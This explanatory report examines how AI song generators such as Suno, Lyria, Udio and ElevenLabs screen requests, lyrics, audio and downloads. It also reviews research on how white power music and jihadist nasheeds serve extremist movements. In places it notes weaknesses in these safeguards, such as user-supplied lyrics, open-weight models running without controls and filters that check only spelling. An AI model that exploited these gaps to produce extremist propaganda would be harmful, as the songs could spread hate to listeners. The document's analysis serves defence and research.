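# Safeguards against extremist use of AI-generated music and audio

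## What do AI music generators do, and where can misuse be stopped?

A song generator is an AI model that produces a recording, often with vocals, from a text description, lyrics or a reference recording. Since late 2023, these tools have let anyone with a web browser turn a sentence into a finished song. Suno, the best-known one, says more than 100 million people have used it, and more than two million pay for it, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026). Much of what users make is private and harmless, such as the lullabies for children and songs for partners that Suno's chief executive mentions in *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly* (Shulman, 2026).

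Extremists use the same tools. In *GAI Music Creation Tool Suno Has Been Weaponized to Promote Hate*, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that monitors antisemitism and extremism, reports finding "a vast library of disturbing songs" from Suno. Companies have introduced safeguards against such songs, each acting at a particular step between the typed request and the song on a listener's phone. Following one song through all the steps helps to explain these safeguards.

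### One request, step by step

*Music Arena* (Kim, Chi and colleagues, 2025) describes a public test site where visitors type a request, such as "folk song about a cat named Chamomile", hear songs from two competing models and vote for the better one. The site is a good guide because its builders have published how it works.

A language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) screens the request before any music model receives it. Kim and colleagues instructed it to reject references to copyrighted music, culturally insensitive themes and explicit themes, including swearing that would be odd for the style (in a nursery rhyme, for example, but not in heavy metal). The Chamomile request passes, and the language model then infers that a song about a cat needs words, so the request must go to a music model that can sing. This check is the earliest point at which a service can refuse a particular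 song. Commercial services have their own versions. Suno warns on its help pages that a song may not generate if the request includes derogatory terms, excessive profanity or the names of well-known people.

The lyrics come next, and some commercial models write them together with the audio. The open models SongGen and ACE-Step need the words in advance, so Kim and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write them. Suno has a separate lyric-writing model, ReMi, according to the investment researchers at Contrary Research. Users can also supply their own text, and Google's *Generate music with Lyria 3.5* explains how to submit complete lyrics with the verses and choruses labelled.

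A language model asked to write lyrics can refuse to produce a hateful verse. That safeguard is missing when users supply finished lyrics, so safety depends much more on the lyric filter, which checks the prompt or lyrics and can block a song before the model generates it. These filters range from lists of forbidden terms to language models that assess the whole text.

The conversion of words into sound is the least public part of the process. Suno and Udio, another commercial generator, have never fully disclosed their methods, as Lei, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LeVo*, point out. Their own system, which they developed at Tencent and several Chinese universities, is better documented. LeVo works with tokens. A piece of software called a codec compresses a recording into a sequence of symbols from a fixed vocabulary, and can also turn such a sequence back into sound. Once songs are sequences,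 a language model can learn to continue them much as a text model continues a sentence. Let C stand for the inputs: the lyrics, an optional description (folk, gentle, acoustic guitar) and an optional reference recording. The model produces the tokens S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on, one at a time, and the probability of the whole song is

p(S | C) = p(S₁ | C) × p(S₂ | S₁, C) × p(S₃ | S₁, S₂, C) × …

Each new token depends on the inputs and on every token before it, so Chamomile's chorus can return with the same tune. These tokens represent voice and instruments together and determine the melody, rhythm and tempo. A smaller network then adds two finer streams, one for the voice and one for the accompaniment, and the codec reconstructs the audio from those two streams.

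The last stage of LeVo uses diffusion, a method that starts from random noise and removes it until a compressed version of the sound is left. Other generators also use diffusion to compose the music. Google's Lyria 3 is one of them, according to its model card, Google DeepMind's *Lyria 3* (2026). The Batch's *Gemini’s Music Generator* compares the process to how image generators turn noise into a picture. The newer Lyria 3.5 plans the structure of verses and choruses before it generates audio, and returns the lyrics with the recording.

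Developers can shape a music model before it generates anything, which matters because a hateful song may be hard to recognize from a partial sequence of tokens. For Lyria 3, Google DeepMind lists filtering of the training data, fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback. It also had specialist teams outside the development group look for weaknesses. The model card includes results on audio fidelity and on how closely songs follow their prompts, but no figure for how often hateful requests succeed.

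### Reference recordings and voices

Users can guide the sound with recordings and other media as well as text. LeVo accepts a reference recording along with the lyrics and generates a song in that recording's style without further training. Suno's current model accepts audio, images and video as well as text, and can combine the vocals from one of a user's songs with the drums from another, according to Suno's *Introducing v6* (2026). Suno's Voices feature lets users capture their own voice for use in songs, according to Contrary Research.

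Limits on voice and style apply at this point. Google blocks requests to Lyria 3.5 for a specific artist's voice. Its rule in the Gemini chatbot was looser when Lyria 3 launched, treating a named artist as "broad creative inspiration", according to the announcement reproduced in Tech Buzz Ireland's *Gemini app*. Suno, by Shulman's account, replaces the artist's name with a description of musical characteristics, and outside firms such as Audible Magic and Musixmatch help it screen uploaded recordings and lyrics for unauthorised use of artists' work.

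All of these controls exist to protect artists. Someone who writes an original racist song and has a generic folk voice sing it violates none of them. Much of what the music industry has won from AI companies in the past year or two also protects artists and would not prevent such a song, so safeguards that a company describes as extensive may not address this kind of misuse.

### The finished recording and its release

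After decoding, Chamomile is an audio file that the service can check before handing it over. *Moderation at the Crossroads*, from the UChicago Data Science Institute, notes of AI tools in general that they must judge both the instruction and the response, whereas message boards only have to check what people post. Checking the response is especially useful for songs, because a lyric filter checks how words are spelled, not how they sound to a listener. Lyrics transcription software, which turns sung words back into text, would let a service check what the voice actually sings.

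Lei and colleagues already used speech recognition in a similar way, though to improve quality. They compared the sung words with the intended lyrics, counted the errors, and trained LeVo to favour the more accurate of two versions. So the components exist, but how far companies use them against hate is harder to establish. On its *Safety Center* page, Suno mentions "safeguards built into the generation process" but does not describe them.

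The service can also add a watermark, an inaudible signal in the audio that software can later detect. Google puts one, SynthID, into everything Lyria generates. Shulman announced in August 2026 that Suno would adopt watermarking within weeks. A watermark can help a platform or an investigator find out where a recording came from, but it doesn't prevent anyone from making or playing a song.

The user can then download the song, if the service allows it. Suno introduced download limits in September 2026 to make it harder for bad actors to export music in bulk, according to its *Upcoming Changes FAQ*. Udio disabled downloads entirely when it settled a copyright lawsuit with Universal Music Group, as The Decoder's *Udio’s copyright deal with Universal Music frustrates users* reported. By July 2026 it had also chosen copy-protection software for its streams, according to Advanced Television's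 *Udio chooses BuyDRM to protect AI music platform* (2026). Caps like Suno's would hamper someone who wants to flood streaming services with thousands of tracks, but they do little to stop a propagandist, who may need only one good song. Even a free Suno account includes up to seven trial downloads, according to Suno's *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service*, and users can still share songs from their library without downloading them.

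The last step is uploading the song. Constantin (2026) reported in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* that Suno songs can now become eligible for distribution through Believe and TuneCore, which deliver music to the same stores and platforms as conventional releases. Users can also post the file on a social network or in a chat channel. After upload, the platform that hosts the song decides whether to remove or restrict it.

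The generator's owner can still act against the user's account. Under Suno's *Community Guidelines* (2026), the company can remove songs, warn users, and suspend them temporarily or ban them permanently. Users can appeal. Shulman adds that the company refers cases to the authorities where appropriate. It finds violations through automated systems, its own moderators and user reports. A ban makes it harder for the user to produce another song but does not remove copies already circulating elsewhere.

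### Hosted services, open models and the current field

Nearly everything above assumes a hosted service, in which the model runs on a company's computers and every request passes through them. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's controls. When it runs on a private computer, there is no account to suspend, and a prompt check or watermark works only if the user leaves it in place. The developer's choices about training data still affect what the downloaded model can produce, and platforms can still moderate songs that users upload.

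A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers. When Suno launched its v6 models on 9 September 2026, it planned to retire all its earlier ones the same day, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music, BMG* (2026). Copyright drove that decision, but a company could also retire a model that proved easy to abuse. It could not do so once people had downloaded the model's files.

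Four hosted generators matter most in December 2026: Suno, Google's Lyria, ElevenLabs Music and Udio. Google DeepMind's *Lyria 3.5* page presents Lyria 3.5 as the company's most advanced music model. It reached Gemini users in September, according to *Google brings its Lyria 3.5 music model to every Gemini user* (Constantin, 2026), which put a song generator in front of chatbot users who had not sought one out. ElevenLabs, until recently known mainly for synthetic speech, released its latest model a week later. *Introducing Music v2.5, our best music model yet* (Mulliner, 2026) sets out the new download rules. Udio's future lies in a joint platform with Universal, which was still in development in September, according to ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group Teams With ElevenLabs to Launch Fan-Focused AI Remix Platform* (2026).

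| Generator | Current version | How a song leaves the service | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suno | v6 and v6-wild for paying users, v6-mini for everyone | Up to 7 downloads ever on a free account; 20 a month on Pro, 60 on Premier | Suno |
| Google Lyria | Lyria 3.5, plus Lyria 3 Clip for 30-second pieces | Audio file, with a watermark | Google |
| ElevenLabs Music | v2.5 | 5 lossless downloads a day on a free account, 400 a month on Pro; none for tracks that reference other artists' songs | Mulliner |
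| Udio | Existing service, with a Universal platform to follow | No downloads | The Decoder |
| Open models that sing | ACE-Step and SongGen, among others | The file is on the user's computer from the start | Kim and colleagues |

Lei and colleagues, who released the code for the open model LeVo, rated its songs as competitive with those of the leading commercial systems in 2025. Several other open models, such as Meta's MusicGen, produce only instrumental music, which matters less for propaganda because it has no words.

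### What counts as misuse

Three definitions help in deciding which songs to stop. Radicalization is the process by which a person comes to hold extremist beliefs. Extremist mobilization means moving people from sympathy to action for an extremist cause, such as joining, giving money, recruiting or committing violence. Many people who hold extreme views never act on them. Propaganda is material made or spread to win or keep support for a cause, whether or not it changes anybody's mind.

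Songs that a safeguard might stop also differ greatly in how society treats them. Unlawful incitement urges listeners towards violence or another crime in a way that meets the country's legal test, which is hard to meet in the United States. Lawful hate demeans people for their race, religion or a similar trait without meeting that test. A company may still forbid it, as Suno does in guidelines that also ban credible threats of violence and terrorism. Hard-edged political protest attacks a government, a war or a policy, sometimes unfairly or with violent imagery, and a service that blocks it suppresses ordinary political speech.

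ADL's collection includes songs that are hard to classify. One praises the man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, but glorifying a massacre is not necessarily incitement to further violence. Another is written as a love song and alludes to burning down a federal building. Whether that is a threat, a fantasy or a bad joke depends on who is singing it to whom. A third is a sarcastic song about joining the army to fight for Israel, which ADL connects to a conspiracy theory about a secret draft. That reading is plausible because the song appeared on a far-right Telegram channel, but at an anti-war rally the same song might pass for satire.

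A lyric filter checks only the text, without information about where the song will be posted, and a protest song and a threat can use nearly identical words. Stricter settings will therefore block some legitimate songs, and looser ones will let some hateful songs through. Some propaganda songs also have no objectionable lyrics, such as a sentimental ballad about homeland and loyalty that serves a racist movement.

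## What does music do for extremist movements?

A racist movement can have good reasons to want a ballad with no hateful words in it. Sociologists worked out most of those reasons long before AI could write songs, by studying white power music, which is music of any genre made within or for racist movements, with lyrics that promote white supremacy. *White Power music and the mobilization of racist social movements* (Corte and Edwards, 2008) explains what the music does for these movements. It draws on Ugo Corte's interviews between 2002 and 2004 with musicians, promoters and people at organisations that monitor them, as well as interviews by another researcher, Les Back, and lyrics, newsletters and websites.

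Corte and Edwards start from resource mobilization theory, the idea that a movement needs a mix of money, people, culture and other resources to operate and grow. They find that music, a resource racist movements make for themselves, raises money, turns an ideology into a shared identity, and recruits people, especially the young.

All three go back to the genre's beginnings in Britain in the late 1970s. Left-wing groups were using concerts such as Rock Against Racism to reach young punk fans. Steve Silver, who edited the anti-fascist magazine *Searchlight*, recalled that the National Front, a far-right party, couldn't attract young people because it had nothing comparable. The party therefore backed Ian Stuart Donaldson, the singer of the band Skrewdriver, and founded a record label with him. Patrick Harrington, who was involved with the party, remembered the music as "a big earner", helped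 by sales of badges and patches.

These interviews are good evidence of what organisers were trying to do but weaker evidence that it worked, since promoters like to sound effective and the people who monitor them have reasons to believe their claims. Corte and Edwards acknowledge that it is hard to estimate how deeply the music affects anyone's politics.

### How songs turn an ideology into an identity

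Researchers who study social movements distinguish ideology, a fairly stable set of beliefs, from framing, the continual work of presenting those beliefs by choosing what to stress and what to leave out so that a particular audience will respond. According to Corte and Edwards, white power promoters frame their music as authentic, oppositional and persecuted.

The bands' claim to authenticity rests largely on their lack of commercial success. Promoters tell fans that the bands could be rich if they toned down their message but have refused to sell out. Corte and Edwards suggest instead that the bands may simply be unable to compete with the major record companies.

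The oppositional frame came mainly from William Pierce, who led the National Alliance, an American white supremacist organisation, and owned the label Resistance Records. He called white power songs "resistance music" and grouped them with punk and metal, whose fans he hoped to win over. But he argued that white power bands' rebellion was constructive because it served their race, while other bands' rebellion was merely nihilistic. This argument could appeal to alienated teenagers by giving their anger a purpose.

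Promoters' claims of persecution vary with the law. In Europe, they point to bans on Holocaust denial and incitement. In the United States, where the Constitution protects the music, they warn that similar bans are coming and complain that violent rap sells openly while their own records do not. Bands have deliberately provoked outrage from the start, and promoters cite that outrage as proof of victimhood. This creates a problem for safeguards, because each song that a company blocks or removes gives promoters another example. A removal can therefore have some propaganda value, though that is hardly a reason to leave the songs up.

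A listener who accepts all this sees himself as a soldier in a defensive war, and buying a record as a small act of service. Activists had learned that the open aggression of the 1970s and early 1980s put off many potential recruits, so they moved towards a language of pride, survival and self-defence. Corte and Edwards argue that music suits this language because people experience it emotionally and in company, and because they play it repeatedly. George Burdi, who co-founded Resistance Records and later renounced racism, calculated how often a listener would hear one slogan. It occurred eight times in a song, so someone who played the song five times a week would hear it 40 times a week, or 160 times a month. Few people would read a leaflet that often. The calculation doesn't show whether the listener comes to believe the slogan.

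### Why vague lyrics can recruit better than explicit ones

A band whose name explicitly refers to genocide can't perform openly in much of Europe. Even in the United States, Corte and Edwards argue, such a name puts off everyone who isn't already committed. A band with an innocuous name and songs about pride can play to strangers, and its fans can more easily defend it against objections. Some bands also use coded language, words that seem harmless to outsiders but carry an extremist meaning for insiders, so the same song can appeal to both newcomers who miss the reference and longtime supporters who enjoy it.

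Songs draw an audience to white power festivals, but speeches set out the movement's agenda much more directly. Between bands, a movement leader goes on stage for a few minutes and explains the politics behind the songs. Corte and Edwards quote the sociologists Ron Eyerman and Andrew Jamison on this difference: "music suggests interpretation, ideology commands it."

Corte and Edwards's most striking example of a band reaching the mainstream is Ultima Thule, a Swedish group that mixed rock with folk melodies and recorded several versions of the national anthem. In the early 1990s it earned one platinum and three gold albums and became the first Swedish group to have three albums in the national Top 20 at once. Corte and Edwards treat this as the stealth strategy working almost too well. The band rejects the white power label and says it opposes racism. The ethnomusicologist Benjamin Teitelbaum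 considers the label too simple, but he calls the band's relationship with neo-Nazism dubious. A lyric filter is unlikely to classify the band reliably when scholars who know its history disagree.

Interest in such music went well beyond organised racists. Sweden's Centre for Migration Studies and National Council of Crime Prevention surveyed 8,000 Swedes aged 12 to 19 in 1997, and 12.2 percent said they listened to white power rock sometimes or often. That is surely far more teenagers than ever joined a racist group, so listening was at most a first step, and most listeners went no further.

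Many white power songs are explicit. Grosholz and Pieri (2020), in *A Skinhead at Heart with a Hate-Filled Mind*, analysed the lyrics of 337 songs by seven bands and found that they tell one connected story. In this story, white societies are under threat from immigration, liberalism and media that the songwriters believe Jews control, and the remedy is extreme violence and vigilante justice. Germanaz (2019), in *Singing for a White ‘City upon a Hill’*, finds a similar plot in American songs from the 1990s to the 2010s. The white man begins as the captive of a hostile society, becomes a hunter of his supposed captors, and emerges from a racial war reborn. She traces the plot to colonial and frontier stories in which settlers endure captivity and then renew themselves by fighting Native Americans. This plot is useful to a violent movement because a character who starts as a victim can attack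 people and still think he is defending his own people.

This is hard to reconcile with the argument for vagueness. Perhaps the mild songs are for strangers and the violent ones keep existing members keen, which would fit what Corte and Edwards say about band names. But seven bands are too few to show how common each type of song is, and Corte and Edwards don't compare how many recruits each type brings in. The balance may also have changed over time. In Colorado Public Radio's *What Does Music Say About The Future Of White Nationalism?*, Teitelbaum describes a move from the aggressive skinhead rock that dominated the 1990s to mournful songs about a dying white race. Those songs keep the threat in the story Grosholz and Pieri describe, and can presumably leave listeners to work out the remedy.

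### Project Schoolyard: from a free CD to a concert

In September 2004 Panzerfaust Records, a neo-Nazi label in Minnesota, began a campaign to give a 20-song sampler CD to American schoolchildren. The Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), an American organisation that tracks hate groups, described the plan in *Neo-Nazi Label Woos Teens with Hate-Music Sampler*. The label intended to distribute 100,000 copies, which volunteers could buy for 15 cents each and give away at middle and high schools. Education Week (2004) reported that the label kept the artwork inconspicuous.

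According to Corte and Edwards, the plan was for an activist to give a teenager the CD. Because it was a gift, the teenager would feel slightly obliged to the activist, and the songs would give them something to talk about when they next met. If the teenager liked the music and got on with the activist, an invitation to a local party or a meeting of sympathisers might follow, and eventually one to a concert. The CD was needed only at the start. Every later step would take up an activist's time and depend on whether the two people liked each other.

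Corte and Edwards say the label chose its most accessible music with the least explicit lyrics for the sampler. But the SPLC quotes lines from the disc that celebrate racist assault and urge listeners to destroy their enemies. Even if the label intended to be subtle, the sampler is a poor example of that approach.

It is also unclear how well the campaign worked. Bryant Cecchini, one of its two organisers, said the first 20,000 copies went in two weeks. Officials at two schools in West Virginia confiscated discs from about 40 students. The label collapsed in January 2005, after Cecchini publicly denounced his business partner for having a Mexican mother, among other things. Soon afterwards he put the total at 40,000 or more, according to Cult Education Institute's *Drug arrest killed hate-music business, owner says*, a reposted newspaper report. The same report adds that no sightings ever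 surfaced in schools in the label's home state. By the time Cecchini launched a second sampler, his figure was about 50,000, according to SPLC's *They’re Back* (2008). All these totals come from Cecchini, who was selling the discs, and they count only copies. It is unknown how many teenagers had a second conversation with an activist, let alone went to a concert.

Cecchini told SPLC that teenagers had no interest in arguments about Auschwitz, but would listen to the message "twice before breakfast every day" if it was set to music.

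Interviews with people who did join are more informative. *Tuning into Hate* (2024), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague, cites research with former members of the German extreme right, 83 percent of whom made their first connections to far-right networks mainly through music. The figure covers only people who joined, so it leaves out listeners who lost interest after a few songs. It also concerns connections to other people, which the disc in the Schoolyard plan could not provide on its own.

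### Money

A white power CD cost just over $2 to produce in the early 2000s and sold for about $15. Interpol estimated in 1999 that the European trade brought in about $3.4 million a year, and Corte and Edwards report that much of it went directly to racist parties and organisations. Raising money within a movement also means that no outside donor can attach conditions to it. In the United States, Social Science Space's *Hate Rock 101* (2012), by a sociologist who had studied skinheads undercover, puts Resistance Records' sales at nearly 100,000 CDs and cassettes a year in its first three years. Pierce's National Alliance bought the label in 1999.

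None of these figures is very reliable, because much of the European trade was illegal and both movement leaders and the organisations that monitor them may overstate sales. In a more recent estimate, ICCT says far-right music festivals in Germany brought in between €1.5 million and €2 million in 2018, and that a small or medium-sized concert makes a profit of between €1,150 and €2,900. The money comes from tickets, food and merchandise, and some of it pays the legal costs of neo-Nazis on trial. Free songs earn a movement very little unless they lead listeners to buy tickets or merchandise.

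### The scene around the songs

Corte and Edwards treat music mainly as a tool. Robert Futrell, Pete Simi and their colleagues focus more on the occasions when members hear it together. They interviewed 59 American white power activists, went to bar concerts and festivals, and made 21 visits to activists' homes, some lasting three weeks. They describe a music scene, meaning the linked concerts, gatherings, shops and online spaces through which a movement's members share music. It has local, translocal and virtual parts.

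The local part consists of house parties, backyard gatherings and small shows. *Free Spaces, Collective Identity, and the Persistence of U.S. White Power Activism* (Futrell and Simi, 2004) argues that activists need places where they can express their beliefs among friends, because almost everyone else is hostile to them. Ordinary venues usually refuse the bands, so shows often take place in basements or on private land. The sociologist who wrote for Social Science Space once had to fill in for a skinhead band's singer, who was too drunk to stand, and steered the musicians towards covers of songs by non-racist punk groups. The show went on without racist lyrics. One anecdote proves little, but it fits the idea that people had come mainly for each other's company.

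The translocal part connects these groups across regions and countries, largely through festivals and records. GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, mapped the Brazilian branch of National Socialist black metal, a neo-Nazi form of heavy metal. Brazilian bands had worked with 111 bands from 35 countries on 140 split albums, which are releases that two or more bands share. ICCT describes organisers in France who book village halls under false pretences and tell ticket-holders the location a few hours beforehand. One such festival, with Polish and Italian bands on the bill, drew about 150 people. The secrecy probably adds to the thrill. At festivals, newcomers also learn how committed neo-Nazis dress, talk and behave, which they would struggle to learn from a CD.

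Between gatherings, members take part in the movement by listening to its music on headphones at school or work and by using online forums. Simi and Futrell found in *Cyberculture and the Endurance of White Power Activism* that online and face-to-face life were closely intertwined. Activists used the internet to find companionship between gatherings and to organise the next one.

Futrell and Simi argue in *The Sound of Hate* that white power activists are united by the parties, bar concerts and festivals where they meet and support one another. "It is not the lyrics that unite Aryans", they write. Activists talk about these events in terms of pride, dignity, love and kinship more than hatred. This evidence comes from committed members, who are the most likely to have enjoyed the events, since anyone who found them dull or repellent had presumably stopped going.

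Futrell and Simi wrote that essay after Wade Michael Page murdered six people at a Sikh temple in Wisconsin in 2012. Page had played in several white power bands, and Simi had interviewed him in California about a decade earlier. They judged that the white power music scene helped solidify his commitment to the movement. Thousands of others have been part of similar scenes without killing anyone, so we can't tell from his case how much the music contributed.

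The hate rock scene was still active in 2025, when one promoter sponsored several shows at American bars and music halls, according to SPLC research cited in Moment's *What Was Neo-Nazi Hate Music Doing in My Town?*. In 2012, a sociologist at Social Science Space had thought the scene seemed to be collapsing in on itself.

### Nasheeds in jihadist propaganda and group life

Jihadist groups use a very different kind of music for some of the same purposes. A nasheed is an Islamic vocal song, usually without instruments. Most are devotional, but jihadist groups use some as propaganda. *Extremist Nasheeds* (Ismail, 2026) dates the modern jihadist kind to the 1970s and 1980s, when Islamist movements were active in Syria, Egypt, Afghanistan and Palestine. Jihadists have generally accepted unaccompanied singing as long as it doesn't resemble Western music or distract listeners from their religious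 duties.

Behnam Said, who was then writing a doctorate on nasheeds at the University of Jena, said in *How nasheeds became the soundtrack of jihad* (Seymat, 2014) that output of jihadist nasheeds grew after the Arab Spring began, when al-Qaeda was no longer the only major force in the jihadist world. In a summary of his research, Said judged that jihadist culture, including nasheeds, was more effective for propaganda and social cohesion than any ideology could be alone. He added that court papers showed young radicals all over the world listened to nasheeds extensively. Futrell and Simi reached a similar conclusion about cohesion in a movement with quite different beliefs.

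The Islamic State took this further than its predecessors. *The Anashid of the Islamic State* traces how the group first borrowed existing jihadist songs and then developed its own sound (anashid is the Arabic plural of nasheed). The group set up a production unit, the Ajnad Foundation, in 2013. Gråtrud (2016), in *Islamic State Nasheeds As Messaging Tools*, examined 17 of the group's songs from December 2013 to March 2015 and found that they kept to a few themes with broad appeal. Almost all were about war. The group's other propaganda also showed softer sides of life under its rule, so the songs seem to have had a narrower purpose.

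Da‘esh also used nasheeds as soundtracks for its videos. *Trends of Anashid Usage in Da‘esh Video Messaging* covers a sample of 755 videos that the group released in 2015, so many that the researchers built software to recognise the audio automatically. Soundtracks bring songs to people who weren't looking for music. Nasheeds are also part of daily life in jihadist groups, where fighters spend some of their free time on poetry and singing.

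Language barriers long limited the songs' reach. Stephane Baele and Charlie Winter indexed 104 Islamic State nasheeds from February 2013 to March 2017, and Ismail notes that only one was available in Indonesian. After 2017 the group's central organisation largely withdrew from Southeast Asia online, and unofficial supporters began to produce and translate songs. One outlet that appeared in 2022 released original nasheeds in Indonesian as well as adaptations. It later closed, but its songs continued to circulate on YouTube.

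Ismail followed a successor group, which she calls MN, on Facebook from August 2024 to October 2025. MN posted more than 70 videos of nasheeds with Indonesian translations, and many of the videos drew over 1,000 views. Members requested particular songs, and the administrator answered promptly. When one member asked for more images of war, the next video included them. Ismail argues that such exchanges give members a stake in the group and a sense of belonging. MN continued after at least two takedowns or disruptions of its account.

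She watched the community from outside and inferred the sense of belonging from what people posted. The requests and replies can be observed directly, and they resemble what happens around a band with a small, loyal following. MN had no band or concert hall, so its members gathered around recordings that other people had made. Much of the administrator's contribution was translating those recordings and replying to comments.

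### What a recording can do without a scene

A recording can carry a message without an activist present. It repeats a slogan each time someone plays it, sets the mood of a video, and reaches a teenager in a town where the movement has no members. Vague lyrics help most in this setting because nobody is there to explain or apologise for the song. The lack of an activist also makes a song's influence hardest to observe here, and Burdi's sums are about as precise as the movement's own evidence gets.

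Recruiting someone fully into a movement depends on personal contact. In the Schoolyard plan, the recording started a conversation and activists had to do the rest of the recruiting. People need contact with others to learn how to behave as a member, find friends and be trusted with the location of a secret concert. Most of the fundraising also requires contact, now that the better-documented income comes from events. The old trade in CDs was a partial exception, since a fan could buy one by post without meeting anybody.

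Music's effect on identity is harder to pin down. Corte and Edwards think that music can make even a private listener feel part of an imagined worldwide community, whereas Futrell and Simi think the bond comes from gatherings. Both can be right if listening starts the feeling and other people sustain it. Ismail's study suggests that those people need not be in the same room, but it doesn't show that a song can sustain the feeling without them.

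Making recordings easier to produce would therefore help some movements more than others. White power rock was never difficult to make, because most of it was simple punk and musicians moved easily from band to band. A movement with plenty of songs and few organisers would gain little from a song generator. In 2017, by contrast, Indonesian supporters of the Islamic State had an audience that wanted nasheeds but almost none in its own language, and volunteers took years to fill the gap.

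## Does extremist music change what listeners think or do?

Filling a gap in the supply of Indonesian nasheeds or racist ballads matters most if the songs change the people who hear them. Three claims are easy to confuse: that extremist music attracts people who already lean towards the movement, that it shifts listeners' attitudes, and, most boldly, that it leads some of them to violence. There is fairly good evidence that people choose music to match what they already think and do. The evidence on attitudes comes mostly from short experiments, and the best-known study of violence concerns a radio station that broadcast talk as well as songs.

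### Who chooses to listen

Fans of white power music very probably hold more racist views than other people, but that doesn't tell us what the music did to them, because they chose to listen to it. The gap between listeners and everyone else has two parts:

gap in attitudes = change the music caused in listeners + gap that would exist if they had never heard it

The second part is selection, meaning that people who already hold extremist views choose the music. A survey that asks people once about their music and their politics cannot separate this from the rest of the link between the two. If selection explains the whole link, removing every song would not change listeners' views, though the movement might still lose money and companionship.

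In *Music and Intergroup Relations*, a review of research on music and conflict between social groups, Harwood (2017) judges that music affects listeners, but probably less than their existing attitudes and behaviour affect what they listen to. People who use a lot of drugs, for example, seek out songs that mention drugs. LSE's *What music genre preference can tell us about attitudes towards race* (2024) proposes using Americans' taste in genres as a measure of their racial attitudes, since a question about music doesn't make people think there is a correct answer. If taste is a good enough guide to attitudes for that purpose, the music racists choose may mainly reflect views they already held.

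Interviews with former members don't show what share of listeners go on to join, which is what a parent or a platform wants to know. ICCT cites a figure that 83 percent of former members made their first connections mainly through music. This seems to fit the description of far-right rock as a "gateway drug", as Germans sometimes call it, but the figure doesn't count listeners who never joined.

An invented example shows how different the two figures can be. Suppose that 12.2 percent of 100,000 teenagers listen to white power rock, as in the Swedish survey of 1997, and that 100 of the teenagers eventually join a racist group, 83 of them listeners. Then about 1 in 150 listeners joins, compared with about 1 in 5,000 of the others. Listening would strongly predict joining, yet more than 99 percent of listeners would never join. The difference between the groups also wouldn't prove that the music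 recruited anyone, since teenagers who were going to join anyway would mostly be listeners too.

The comparison with drugs does suggest one way music could act as a gateway. Harwood cites research by Slater and Henry, who found that teenagers who consumed more music media were more likely to use drugs or alcohol, partly because they spent time with peers who used them. For example, someone who likes heavy metal might look for other metal fans, one of whom offers him cannabis. This process is neither pure selection nor persuasion by the lyrics, and it fits what is known about how people join racist movements. An AI-generated song could work the same way, but only if it led its listeners to other people, for instance through the chat channel where they found it.

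### Seven minutes in a waiting room

Experimenters can avoid the selection problem by choosing what each participant hears. For *Does the Music Matter?*, LaMarre, Knobloch-Westerwick and Hoplamazian (2012) randomly assigned white college students to hear pop, mainstream rock or white power rock.

*Rock, Pop, White Power* (2012), an announcement from the researchers' university, Ohio State, describes a study of 148 undergraduates. The students thought the study was about how to fund campus groups. Each first sat for seven minutes in a waiting room, without a phone or anything to read, while music played softly. The pop included Justin Timberlake and Fergie, and the mainstream rock included Bruce Springsteen and The White Stripes. The white power rock came from bands such as Skrewdriver, Bound for Glory and Prussian Blue, a pair of teenage girls whose music was fairly mellow.

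The students then said how they would divide tuition money among four student groups. The groups' descriptions differed only in affiliation: African American, Latino American, Arab American, and Rural and Agricultural Studies. Rural and Agricultural Studies stood in for a white group, because campuses have no centres for white studies and pre-tests had shown that students strongly associated rural studies with white people.

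| Music in the waiting room | Rural and Agricultural | Latino American | African American | Arab American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 40 pop | about 25% | about 25% | about 25% | about 25% |
| Mainstream rock | about 35% | about 22% | about 22% | about 22% |
| White power rock | about 40% | about 25% | about 16% | about 15% |

These figures come from Ohio State, except for the three 22 percent shares in the mainstream rock row. Ohio State described those shares only as roughly equal, so each is given here as a third of what remained after the largest share. The bottom row adds up to 96 percent, so at least one of its figures must be a loose approximation.

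Press reports disagree about the results. JBHE's *Can Music Play a Role in Racial Prejudice?* (2012) says the African American and Arab American groups each received 15 percent of the funding, which is roughly right. DMY's *Indie rock makes you racist, claims study* says the white power listeners gave 20 percent to each of the three minority groups, which would eliminate the most interesting finding. JBHE also reports that the white power songs had no lyrics about race, almost certainly confusing them with the mainstream rock, which Ohio State describes that way. LaMarre explained that the white power songs sounded much like mainstream rock apart from their lyrics. In Minnesota Daily's *Rock ’n’ roll ’n’ race relations*, she says the songs targeted the two groups whose funding fell.

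Compared with pop, ordinary rock raised the white group's share by about ten points, and white power rock raised it by only about five more. So most of the favouritism appeared without any racist lyrics. According to the researchers, white Americans associate rock with people like themselves, and hearing it brings that association to mind. The white power songs mainly changed which groups lost out. The Latino group kept its quarter of the money, while the African American and Arab American groups each lost nine or ten points. The lyrics are the most likely reason, because the music sounded similar. But the researchers compared different songs by different bands, and a cleaner test would have used the same recordings with and without the racist words.

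The researchers assigned the music at random, so the students' earlier opinions probably don't explain these differences. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that a few minutes of background music the students hadn't chosen can influence a small decision made straight afterwards. LaMarre and colleagues measured each student only once, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasted. It also doesn't show that anyone's beliefs changed. Knobloch-Westerwick thought the music had activated biases that nearly everyone has, and warned against concluding that the students were racists.

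The result for ordinary rock is a reason to doubt that the effect lasts. White Americans have heard rock in shops, cars and bars for decades. If each exposure permanently shifted a tenth of their giving towards their own race, they would by now give very little to other groups. Repeating the study with other listeners would also help. LaMarre told The Lantern, Ohio State's student newspaper, that the team had tried something similar with African American students and rap and found a similar pattern, but couldn't publish it because only nine or ten people took part.

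### Words, tune and tempo

Experiments on violent and demeaning songs in general have mostly had similar results. In a study by Fischer and Greitemeyer, included in Harwood's review, men behaved more aggressively towards women after hearing sexually aggressive lyrics, and women behaved more aggressively towards a man after hearing man-hating lyrics. Like extremist music, these songs demean a whole group of people.

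Lennings and Warburton tried to separate the effect of a song's lyrics from that of its music. They found that violent songs with the lyrics removed still increased aggression, but much less than the lyrics did. This is mildly encouraging for lyric filters, since they act on the part of the song with the larger effect.

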